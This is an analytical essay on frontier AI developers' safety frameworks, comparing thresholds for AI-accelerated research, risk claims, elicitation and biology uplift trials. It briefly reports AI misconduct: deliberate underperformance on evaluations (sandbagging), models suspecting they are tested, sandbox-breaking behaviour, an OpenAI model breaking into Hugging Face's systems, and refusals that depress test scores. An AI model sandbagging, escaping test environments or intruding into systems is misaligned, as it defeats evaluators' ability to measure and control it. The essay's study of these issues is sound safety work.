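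Some statements that look like promises are only recommendations. The main table in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, lists recommendations for the whole industry beside the company's own plans. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". A reader who mistook the recommendations for promises would think the company had committed to far more than it has.

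The advice becomes a promise under certain conditions. If Anthropic has developed a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. As with forecasts, each added condition removes cases in which the promise could be broken. Anthropic also acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions hold, so an outsider could rarely show that it had broken the promise.

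### Three thresholds for the speed of AI research

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, because they worry that every other kind of dangerous ability could then arrive very quickly. The companies word this threshold so differently that their versions are worth comparing.

Anthropic considers its threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably involve automation. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the version the company was rewriting when it assessed Astra, has a Critical level for AI self-improvement. A model reaches that level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace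 for several months. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a level for models whose use has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate.

The table covers the part of each threshold that concerns speed. The last row gives an observation that would contradict a developer's claim that it has not crossed the threshold.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
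|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Overall progress in AI capabilities | Improvement from one model generation to the next | AI progress |
| Baseline | The rate without significant help from AI | The rate in 2024 | Historical rates |
| Quantity | Twice as fast | Five times as fast | "Substantially" faster |
| How long it must last | Not stated | Several months | Not stated |
| Probability required | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
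| Potential falsifier | A doubling that automation plausibly caused and that looks likely to speed up further | New generations arriving about every four weeks for several months | None until the company defines "substantially" |

OpenAI's version is the easiest to refute, because anyone with a list of the company's internal models and their dates could check it, if they agreed on what counts as a generation. It's also the highest threshold. Progress could continue at three or four times its 2024 speed for years without crossing it.

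Anthropic measures progress by multiplication, so doubling the rate squares the yearly gain. In its example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain in "effective" scale. A company progressing at twice that rate makes two normal years' progress in one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times, rather than 18. More generally, if a normal year multiplies effective scale by *g*, a year at *m* times the normal rate multiplies it by *g* to the power *m*.

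Anthropic also distinguishes this from doubling its researchers' productivity, and the two can differ widely. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises the results of an 11-week investigation that METR published on 5 November. Employees who used the most capable internal model thought on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Yet METR estimated that, since October 2025, Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen at only 1.9 times their earlier rate. Researchers may overestimate how much AI helps them, and faster work on some tasks needn't speed up the whole project. If Anthropic had set its threshold at a doubling of self-reported productivity, it would have crossed that threshold long before.

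The baseline has to be defined as carefully as the multiple. Anthropic's threshold requires the current rate of progress to be double both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Suppose a company would expect its scores to rise by 10 points a year without AI's help, but they once rose by 15 a year for three generations because the company was hiring quickly. If scores now rise by 24 points a year, progress is 2.4 times the expected rate but only 1.6 times the fastest, so the company has not crossed the threshold. Someone who attributed part of the earlier rise to AI would leave that period out of the baseline and conclude from the same scores that the company had crossed it.

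In July Anthropic also clarified that it would not count its threshold for automated research as crossed if progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. For example, if research became harder and progress would have fallen to half its old speed, but AI tools kept it steady, the company would depend heavily on AI for its research without having crossed the threshold. Anthropic chose this rule because it wants to catch the start of a self-reinforcing process, and it admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

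People with good access to the evidence have disagreed about whether the line has been crossed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of 15 July had crossed it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) adds that Anthropic's public report put the acceleration below a factor of 2, while METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the line had not been crossed by that date. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a comment that METR researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote after METR's later investigation, saying it looked as if the line had been crossed.

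Some of this uncertainty is statistical. The 95% confidence interval around METR's estimate of 1.9 runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the data are consistent with a rate above or below the threshold. But more data wouldn't settle how plausible it has to be that automation caused the doubling, or how likely further acceleration has to be, for the threshold to be met. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. Someone who accepts both conclusions still has to predict whether the trend will steepen, so applying the threshold requires a forecast even though it looks like a measurement.

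### A threshold met by expectation

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic wrote in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it announced in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met the threshold. It had decided this "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

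Anthropic's policy counts the threshold as met if the company will "observe or expect" a doubling, so an expectation is enough. Including expectations makes sense because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research that produced it is over, and a company that waited for proof would apply its safeguards too late. Anthropic warned in the first version of its prospectus that it might not notice an acceleration until afterwards, and in the second version it admitted that this had already happened.

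Nobody can say what would show the announcement to be wrong, because Anthropic did not name the future models it had in mind, or say how much acceleration it expected from them and when. If progress turned out slower in 2027, the company could reply that the doubling was still to come. Taken literally, "we expect a doubling" describes what Anthropic's staff believe, so only evidence that they believe something else would contradict it. Only someone who has been told the underlying forecast can test it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence that its researchers found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping competitors. The redacted material included forecasts of how future models will score.

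The consequences of the announcement are also unclear. Anthropic's policy defines "highly capable" models as those the company concludes have crossed this threshold. Anthropic attaches several duties to these models, such as obtaining an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers one. If Anthropic declared the threshold crossed because of what it expects, perhaps no existing model counts as highly capable. Anthropic wrote that it was still evaluating the implications.

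Anthropic could fix most of this with a short statement giving the probability that an agreed index of its models' abilities will rise at least twice as fast over the next 12 months as over a named earlier period. If publishing the figure would help competitors, Anthropic could give it to an outside reviewer instead. It would keep the advantage of acting early, and by the end of 2027 people would know whether its expectation was a good one.

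### Claims that the risk is low

Every framework depends on claims about risk, because a threshold has no purpose unless one side of it is safer than the other. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out these claims unusually clearly, as a numbered argument. One claim is that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have unknown "severe pervasive misalignment", meaning seriously harmful goals across most situations that no one has noticed.

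The claim covers the models in the report. It gives their absolute risk in words and has no comparison baseline, since it doesn't address whether Anthropic's models are safer than others. If researchers later found such goals in one of these models, they would show that the misalignment had been there, but that alone wouldn't refute the claim, because something very unlikely can still happen once. Critics would have to show that Anthropic should have given it a higher probability on the evidence it had. The claim also has no natural end date, because a model could pass every examination for a year and still have hidden goals.

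Anthropic supports "very unlikely" with four weaker claims. It judges such misalignment "unlikely" based on experience with earlier models, "somewhat unlikely" based on experiments with deliberately bad training, "somewhat unlikely" based on the actual training process, and "unlikely" based on its own assessment of the models' behaviour. Whether these claims together justify "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are.

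Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the odds start even, "unlikely" means a probability of 20%, and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%. An argument that lowers the probability from 50% to 20% divides the odds by 4, and one that lowers it to 35% divides them by about 1.86. If the four arguments are independent, together they divide the odds by 4 × 1.86 × 1.86 × 4, or about 55, and the probability falls below 2%. If all four rely on the same assumption, for example that a model can't recognise when researchers are studying it, they may be little better than the best one alone, which lowers the probability only to 20%.

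Another claim in the report is that "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that Anthropic has thought of the routes to disaster that matter. Finding a serious route that Anthropic missed would refute it. But the claim rules out every such route, and nobody can search all the possibilities.

OpenAI's main safety claim about a model that reaches one of its levels is that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The company clearly defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. But it gives no probability for "sufficiently" and no period over which to count the risk, so it is unclear whether one such disaster in 50 years would contradict the claim. Google DeepMind makes a model at a critical level generally available only after a governance body has judged the safety case (a structured argument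 that a system is safe enough) adequate. Outsiders could check whether the body met and what it decided, but those are facts about the body, and the claim about risk is in the safety case itself.

METR's reviews show why it helps to separate measurement from risk. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim, which could still be true. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought that they might have crossed the threshold. Asking only whether METR "agreed with Anthropic" would give a misleading answer in both cases.

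### "We cannot rule it out"

Developers increasingly avoid saying whether a model has crossed a threshold. On 18 August 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* still cited only preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold.

"We cannot rule it out" describes OpenAI's evidence and gives very little information about the model. It would have been true whether Astra turned out to be well above the Critical level or below it, and a company that had run no tests could truthfully say the same. Someone could contradict it only by showing that OpenAI already had evidence good enough to exclude the Critical level.

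OpenAI's first statement, quoted by Help Net Security, did include a more informative claim, that Astra had done well on preliminary tests. The statement was also informative because it was new. If a company has ruled out a level for each of its earlier models but doesn't for its latest, then probably either its tests or its models have changed.

A statement with so little content can still be a sound reason to act. Let *p* be the probability that the model is over the line, *L* the loss to expect if it is and the company takes no precautions, and *C* the cost of the precautions. If the precautions would prevent the whole loss, they are worth taking when

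*p* × *L* > *C*, or in other words when *p* > *C*/*L*

If a month of stricter security costs $20 million and would prevent a $5 billion loss, it is worth paying for when the probability of that loss is above 0.4%. If it would prevent only half of the loss, the probability has to be above 0.8%. A developer can justify the precautions without believing that the model is dangerous, as long as it can't lower its estimate of the probability below the relevant figure.

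OpenAI acted this way before it reached a conclusion. It isolated its testing environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened the encryption of the weights and paused work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that it also paused two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and held back its largest planned run of that kind. These later steps came after a different OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so Astra wasn't the only reason for them.

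Anthropic also found a way to act without first settling whether a model could automate research. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold that would have required such a report, but published one anyway. It is much easier to tell whether a new model is clearly better than Opus 4.5 than whether it could automate research, and a mistake about research automation no longer determined whether anyone examined the risk.

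"We cannot rule it out" risks becoming a permanent answer, because it commits the company to no claim about the model that could be proved wrong. A developer that uses the phrase should say roughly how probable it is that the model has crossed the threshold, what result would settle the matter, and when it expects to have that result, which took OpenAI about three weeks to get.

### Computing power, capability, risk and outcomes

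Anthropic substituted an easier question for a harder one, which illustrates the trade-off the Frontier Model Forum described between how easy a threshold is to measure and how close it is to harm. The Forum compared compute, capability and risk thresholds, but not thresholds defined by the harm itself.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets thresholds for both training compute and harm. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers of such models with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for dealing with catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk that a model contributes, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage.

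| What the line is set in | Example | When someone can check it | What could still prevent harm once a model is past the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | More than 10²⁶ operations | Before training begins | The model may not be dangerous, nobody may misuse it, or the safeguards may hold. |
| Capability | OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity | After training, by testing | Nobody may misuse the ability, or the safeguards may hold. |
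| Risk | A limit on the yearly chance of a major attack | Only by estimating it | Luck |
| Outcome | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident | After the incident | Nothing, because the harm has happened. |

A threshold defined by outcomes works well for deciding afterwards who was responsible, but it gives no warning. Lawmakers can make it useful in advance by basing it on the probability of such an outcome, but it then becomes a risk threshold, and someone has to estimate that probability.

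In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argued that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds, because they define directly how much risk is too much, but that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably enough to depend on risk thresholds. They recommended that companies decide on an acceptable level of risk, use it to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those when making decisions.

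Suppose a company will accept a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that its model enables a major attack. It estimates that 10 groups a year will try to use the model for one, and that its safeguards will stop 95% of them. That leaves an average of half a group a year, so the model can give each group that gets through at most about a 1 in 500 chance of success. The company can then look for tasks that only a model with that much ability could complete. But if 100 groups try instead of 10, the limit drops to 1 in 5,000, and the old capability threshold is ten times too lenient. If a developer publishes only the capability threshold, critics can't see these estimates or tell which one to dispute.

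The California law also prohibits a developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, or about its compliance with its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. In the terms used here, the law covers risk claims and reports about promises, but it can do little about claims that are too vague to be false.

Companies have responded by writing separate documents for regulators. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit the California law and the European Union's code of practice, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis for its own decisions (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic's policy likewise uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, and the company deals with legal definitions elsewhere. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (thezvi) lists complaints from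 Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company's recent conduct, who said that its compliance document is weaker than its main policy and has no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company. He also objected to a bill that Anthropic had drafted for Congress, which he thought would set an enormously high bar for the government to block a dangerous model. Anyone quoting a company's threshold has to check which document it comes from, because the company may be legally answerable for one wording and not for another.

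### Rewriting a vague threshold

Anthropic's threshold for less advanced chemical and biological weapons covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them, if the weapons have serious potential for catastrophic damage. The threshold specifies the people fairly well, but it doesn't specify what the model's help should be compared with, which could be a search engine or last year's models. It also gives no figure for "significantly" and no time limit for the task.

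A claim that a model is below this line could be rewritten as follows:

> In a trial that ends by 1 June 2027, 200 science graduates with no laboratory experience will attempt a harmless procedure that calls for similar skills. Half of them, chosen at random, will have the model with its safeguards turned off, and the other half will have only the internet. After eight weeks, the success rate in the group with the model will be no more than 10 percentage points higher than in the other group.

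This prediction has a subject, a baseline, a quantity and a date, and a difference of 15 points would contradict it. It still needs a rule for results that fall close to the limit by chance.

It also leaves out much of what people were worried about. A harmless procedure may be easier or harder than the real one. The trial doesn't test whether people can obtain materials or use a weapon, and eight weeks is less time than a determined group would take. An average over 100 people could hide one talented person who succeeded only because of the model. And a developer that knows the exact test can, even without meaning to, train a model that does badly on it and well on everything similar.

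In October 2024, Anthropic gave reasons of this sort when it stopped naming its tests in advance. It argued that tests fixed beforehand might miss new dangers or raise the alarm too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. In its current policy, Anthropic writes that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on the evaluations that will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. These are good objections to using one fixed test forever, but a company could still keep the broad wording as a definition of what it fears and publish a narrow, dated claim like the one above for each new model before it sees the results. It could then change the test as often as it liked between models.

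### How outsiders rate the frameworks

The gaps in these three companies' documents are common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Lily Stelling and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 52%. Almost none of the frameworks quantified acceptable risk or specified a capability level at which the company would pause development.

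A score like this mostly measures what a company has written down. A company could raise its score by adding a number it had no way to estimate, while a company that behaved carefully without saying so would score badly. The ratings also predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, so they don't cover the version now in force. METR's reviews go deeper because its staff saw unpublished evidence and asked whether it supported the conclusions, but the reviews cover only one kind of risk at one company.

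Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI made a more basic criticism in *Declare and Justify* (2024). A developer that relies on evaluations assumes that it has thought of all the important threats, that its test tasks are good stand-ins for the real ones, and that its testers have brought out the model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart thought that nobody could justify many of these assumptions at the time. They wanted regulators to make developers state and defend their assumptions, and to halt development if the defence was inadequate.

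If they are right, a plan to continue until a model crosses a threshold implies a good deal of confidence that the company never states. If a plan depends on five independent assumptions, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five hold is about 77%, which few people would accept as protection against a catastrophe. The assumptions may not be independent, though, and the failure of one may lead to a late warning rather than a disaster, so the figure shows only why each assumption needs to be very likely to be true.

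Developers can fairly object that having to justify every assumption would stop all development, since no one can prove that a list of threats is complete. Barnett and Thiergart would probably accept that consequence, but most developers would not. Stating assumptions is much easier than proving them, though, and Anthropic has partly done this. It lists "threat modeling is sufficient" among its claims, so critics know what they would have to find to prove it wrong.

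## Choosing a test that can show the claim false

Stating assumptions helps critics only if somebody then runs a test that could show the developer's claim to be false. Such a test is most needed for a rule-out claim, which is a claim that a model can't do something dangerous. One success refutes the claim, but no number of failures can prove it, so a developer's evidence for it is only a list of failed attempts. Developers mostly choose those attempts themselves, and a half-hearted attempt can fail where a serious one would have succeeded.

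### How hard the testers tried

In 2025 Anthropic ran two of its models on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.24 and the previous version scored 0.21. METR had already measured a score of 0.51 for that previous version on the same tasks. Anthropic noted that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's, but the two teams' scores for the same model differed by ten times as much as Anthropic's scores for the two models. Google DeepMind once reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability with a single attempt at each task, and about 0.72 with several attempts.

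Several attempts are often the fairer measure, since a user can try many times and keep the best result. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 5%, the chance is 5% for one try, 40% for ten and 92% for fifty.

Weak elicitation makes a rule-out claim harder to prove false. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its model can do X, and that a model without the ability always fails the test. If a capable model would pass 95% of the time under strong elicitation, a failure lowers the probability that the model can do X to about 5%. If a capable model would pass only 30% of the time under weak elicitation, a failure lowers the probability only to about 41%. The developer could report "the model failed" in both cases, but only the first failure gives it much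 reason to release the model.

How hard testers should try to draw out a model's abilities depends on who might misuse it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) advises testers to match what realistic attackers could achieve with their resources. They should also leave some margin, because people keep finding better prompts and tools for months after a release. For misuse by outsiders, testers can gain an advantage by using a version without safety training, which the public never gets. If they still fail, a less well-equipped attacker will probably fail too. Testers have no such advantage when testing what a model might do on its own, because the model may know how to use its abilities in ways the testers don't.

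### What else has to be true

Elicitation is one of several auxiliary assumptions behind a test. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that physicists never test a hypothesis by itself, because they also rely on assumptions about their instruments and the circumstances. The American philosopher W. V. Quine later extended this to knowledge in general, and philosophers call it the Duhem–Quine problem. For a capability test, let *C* be the claim that the model can do X, and let *A* stand for all the auxiliary assumptions together:

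If *C* and *A* are both true, the model will pass.

If the model fails, at least one of *C* and *A* is false, but logic doesn't tell us which.

It can be right to blame the assumption. When nineteenth-century astronomers saw Uranus stray from the path that Newton's theory predicted, they kept the theory and gave up the assumption that they knew of every planet. They worked out where an unseen planet would have to be, and in 1846 they found Neptune. They tried the same with Mercury, whose orbit also differed from the prediction, but nobody found the extra planet, and this time Newton's theory was at fault. Blaming the assumption was reasonable in both cases because astronomers could check it by looking for the planet.

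A capability test usually depends on five assumptions.

| Assumption | Result that misleads if it is false | How the failure would show | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tasks stand for the real ability. | A pass or a fail | Scores don't match what happens in realistic trials. | Expert review of the tasks, and comparison with a realistic trial |
| Elicitation was full. | A fail | Another team gets more out of the same model. | A separate team, with many attempts and extra training |
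| The answers had not leaked into the training data. | A pass | The score drops on new questions. | Unpublished questions |
| The model did not hold back. | A fail | It refuses, or does strangely badly on easy tasks. | A version without safety training, and study of its reasoning |
| The test environment was as described. | A pass or a fail | Logs show missing tools or unexpected connections. | Inspection before and after the test |

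Leaked answers make a model look more able than it is, so they weaken a critic's case that a high score shows danger. A model that fails despite the leak is even more likely to lack the ability. Poor elicitation and a model that holds back are worse problems for a developer trying to rule out a capability, because they can make the model look less able than it is.

The first assumption is strict because a failure is reassuring only if success at the test task is necessary for success at the dangerous one, which it isn't if there is a second route to the same harm. Anthropic reported a test with a related weakness in its September 2026 system card (the document that accompanies a model's release) for Claude Mythos 5.1. In the test, a model must design pieces of DNA that would assemble into a virus and get past the checks run by companies that make DNA to order. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria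 for one virus out of ten, well short of the ten that Anthropic had set as its "low concern" level. The low score is less reassuring than it would be with reliable grading. Anthropic warned that the automatic grading may reject designs that would work and accept some that wouldn't, and it plans to drop the test.

Leaked test answers are easier to deal with. For two of its other biology tests, Anthropic used unpublished data from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, so the model could not have seen the answers in training.

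A model can openly underperform on a test by refusing to answer. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in some of its biology tests. After correcting for refusals, SecureBio ranked those two above a newer, unreleased model that had set a record on its virology test. Developers try to avoid refusals by testing a "helpful-only" version, trained without the usual safeguards. But the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 still sometimes refused, and Anthropic suspected that its scientific judgement was worse than the released model's, which modestly reduced the company's confidence in its conclusions.

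Deliberate underperformance (sandbagging) is harder to detect because a model that hides an ability well scores the same as one that lacks it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the latest Claude models more often say they suspect a test than other recent ones do. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Suspicion doesn't show that a model is holding back, but evaluators can no longer rule that out on the grounds that the model is unaware of the test. Anthropic looks for other evidence by monitoring training, reading transcripts of the models' work inside the company and studying the models' internal workings.

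The last assumption can also fail. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that some tests it had thought were closed off had been connected to real systems.

### Making developers state the assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish their assumptions for outside experts to review, and regulators to halt development when a developer can't justify them. Where a justification is inadequate, they would allow no conclusion beyond the particular tests. A developer could say, for example, that the model failed these 200 tasks, but not that it lacks the capability being tested.

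They think a developer with enough expert help might justify the assumption that it has thought of every route a human attacker would find. They see no way at present to justify the same assumption for a model acting on its own, which might notice routes that no human has considered.

Tests meant to give warning of a future model's abilities need further assumptions. The developer looks for a precursor, a lesser ability that should appear before the dangerous one, and plans to stop when the precursor appears. This works only if the precursor has to come first and enough training separates the two for somebody to run a test in between. If a developer tests every time it doubles the computing power used in training, and the dangerous ability needs only 1.5 times as much as the precursor, both may appear between one test and the next. Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can yet predict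 whether there will be a gap or how large it will be.

The Frontier Model Forum recommends many of the same checks, including checking for leaked answers, testing versions of the model that seldom refuse, and looking for signs of sandbagging. It presents them as good practice for a company's own staff, whereas Barnett and Thiergart want publication and a penalty. The Forum is also wary of fixing methods in advance, because testers often discover a test's flaws only when they run it. That is true, but a developer could publish its plan and then each change, with the reason for it. Readers could then judge whether a change fixed a flaw in the test or just helped the developer avoid a bad result.

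### Which result would have changed the conclusion?

A developer could satisfy all five assumptions and still learn nothing if it would have drawn the same conclusion whatever the score. Leading companies' 2025 evaluation reports often did not make clear whether a different score would have changed the conclusion.

When OpenAI released its model o3, it wrote that several biology evaluations put its models on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices to make known biological threats. It reported four evaluations. Scores on one were close to the top of the scale, and o3 matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI didn't explain why these results put o3 just below the threshold, or what result would have put it above. Google DeepMind said that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet consistently or completely get people through the key stages of making a weapon. It gave scores on six multiple-choice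 tests, but no human scores for comparison. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological abilities but that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did not. It mentioned thresholds for many of its tests, but mostly didn't explain what they meant or which ones had led to its conclusion.

A developer has less to explain when its model scores low. Google DeepMind's cybersecurity results were poor enough to make its conclusion believable, although it didn't say what would have changed that conclusion. OpenAI's research agent, Deep Research, solved 70% of a set of professional-level hacking exercises, and OpenAI still concluded that its models lacked dangerous ability in that field. It may have had good reasons, but it didn't say whether a score of 90% would have changed its conclusion, so readers couldn't tell whether the exercises could have shown the claim false.

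### The zone of ambiguity in biology

A developer can run many tests for biological risk and still be unable to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic gave this as its example of a "zone of ambiguity", its phrase for cases where a model has clearly come close to a threshold but may or may not have crossed it. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards anyway. But it had hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade governments and competitors to act, and its own uncertainty left it with a weak case.

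The kinds of test that developers use differ in which claims they could refute. The Frontier Model Forum describes three.

| Kind of test | Time it takes | Claim that a clear result could refute |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with an earlier model on standard benchmarks | Days | "The new model is no more capable than one we already judged safe." |
| Test of a bottleneck, a skill that attackers need and usually lack | A few days to a couple of weeks | "The model can't supply this skill." |
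| Simulation of a large part of an attack, with and without the model | Months, if people do laboratory work | "The model doesn't help people much in practice." |

A quick test of knowledge is most informative when the model fails it. A model that can't answer basic questions about viruses probably can't guide a novice through making one, but passing doesn't show that it can. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in the laboratory, human experts average 0.221 and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, so only a much harder test could now produce a failure that suggests the model lacks this ability.

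These tests also leave out the person using the model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) measured how well novices did on computer-based biology problems with and without AI. AI multiplied their odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), raising their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On the virology test, novices with AI averaged 0.277, above the experts' figure, while those without it averaged 0.051. That result comes close to refuting the claim that models give novices no significant help, provided that answering questions is a good proxy for doing the work.

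Few developers had tested that assumption. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* reported that only one of seven developers, Anthropic, had run a trial on people. In that trial, groups of eight to ten had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Graders scored the plans, and the trial required no lab work.

### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the largest public trial to have put novices in a real laboratory. It came out on 18 February 2026. Six days later, Anthropic said that a trial it had supported had produced ambiguous results. Anthropic didn't name the trial, but the description fits this one.

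The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. They assigned 76 at random to use the internet without AI. The other 77 had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, everyone worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they made doesn't cause disease. Nobody gave them a protocol or told them which materials to use. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each came from.

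The researchers' preregistered main measure was completion of the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI doing anything from cutting novices' chances of success by about three quarters to multiplying them by about two and a half.

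The AI group did better on other measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62.

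The trial's result is good evidence against the claim that mid-2025 models made novices several times more likely to succeed at such tasks, but poor evidence that the models didn't help a fair amount. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but there were so few successes that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the odds.

A very hard task can also make a claim of safety difficult to show false. Suppose a developer had predicted that its model would raise the success rate by no more than 10 percentage points. Since 6.6% of people succeeded unaided, the model could have doubled the success rate and the prediction would still have come true. The developer would have done better to predict a ratio, or to choose a task that perhaps a third of people could finish unaided. The computer tests, by contrast, are too easy for the models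 to fail.

The trial depended on its own auxiliary assumptions. Four in ten members of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and those who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The trial realistically shows what novices got from AI after four hours of training, but it didn't draw out everything the models could offer, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. But the trial also made the work easier than it would be for an attacker, because it supplied a working laboratory and the materials.

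### Why a slow trial describes old models

The models changed while the trial was running. GPT-5 became available to participants about two weeks before the end, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before. Publication came six months after the trial ended. Seven weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reported a "striking leap" in scores on many benchmarks.

The delay matters most when a trial finds that a model does not give novices dangerous help. Developers need this result to rule out an ability, but it goes out of date as soon as a clearly better model appears. A finding that the model does give such help remains useful, because later models are rarely worse.

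The Frontier Model Forum suggests running these expensive trials periodically instead of for every model, and using them to calibrate the quick tests. If people using a model that scores 0.3 on a virology test do no better in the laboratory than people without one, a new model that scores 0.3 is probably no more dangerous. But this only works for scores the trial covered. A trial of models that scored 0.3 can't show how dangerous a model that scores 0.58 is, and the newest models usually score above the range tested.

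### What Anthropic's later reports improved

The biology tests in Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 system card address some of the complaints about the 2025 reports. For most of the tests, Anthropic states what score would count as "notable", and for the two newest it explains why a high score matters. It also says it treats the model as having the less advanced of its two threshold abilities, which concerns known weapons, because it can't be sure the model lacks it.

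The threshold for novel weapons, known as CB-2, is the harder case. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 does not cross this threshold.

The automated tests did little to support that conclusion. In one, the model had to study measurements of RNA sequences and design better sequences. It scored higher than at least three quarters of the 57 people who had taken the test, all from the top of the American job market in machine learning for biology. In the other, it outperformed a specialised program at predicting which altered virus shells would assemble correctly. Anthropic describes both skills as "necessary but insufficient" for designing something new. Poor scores would therefore have been good evidence that the model was below the threshold,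 but the high scores it got could not show that it was above.

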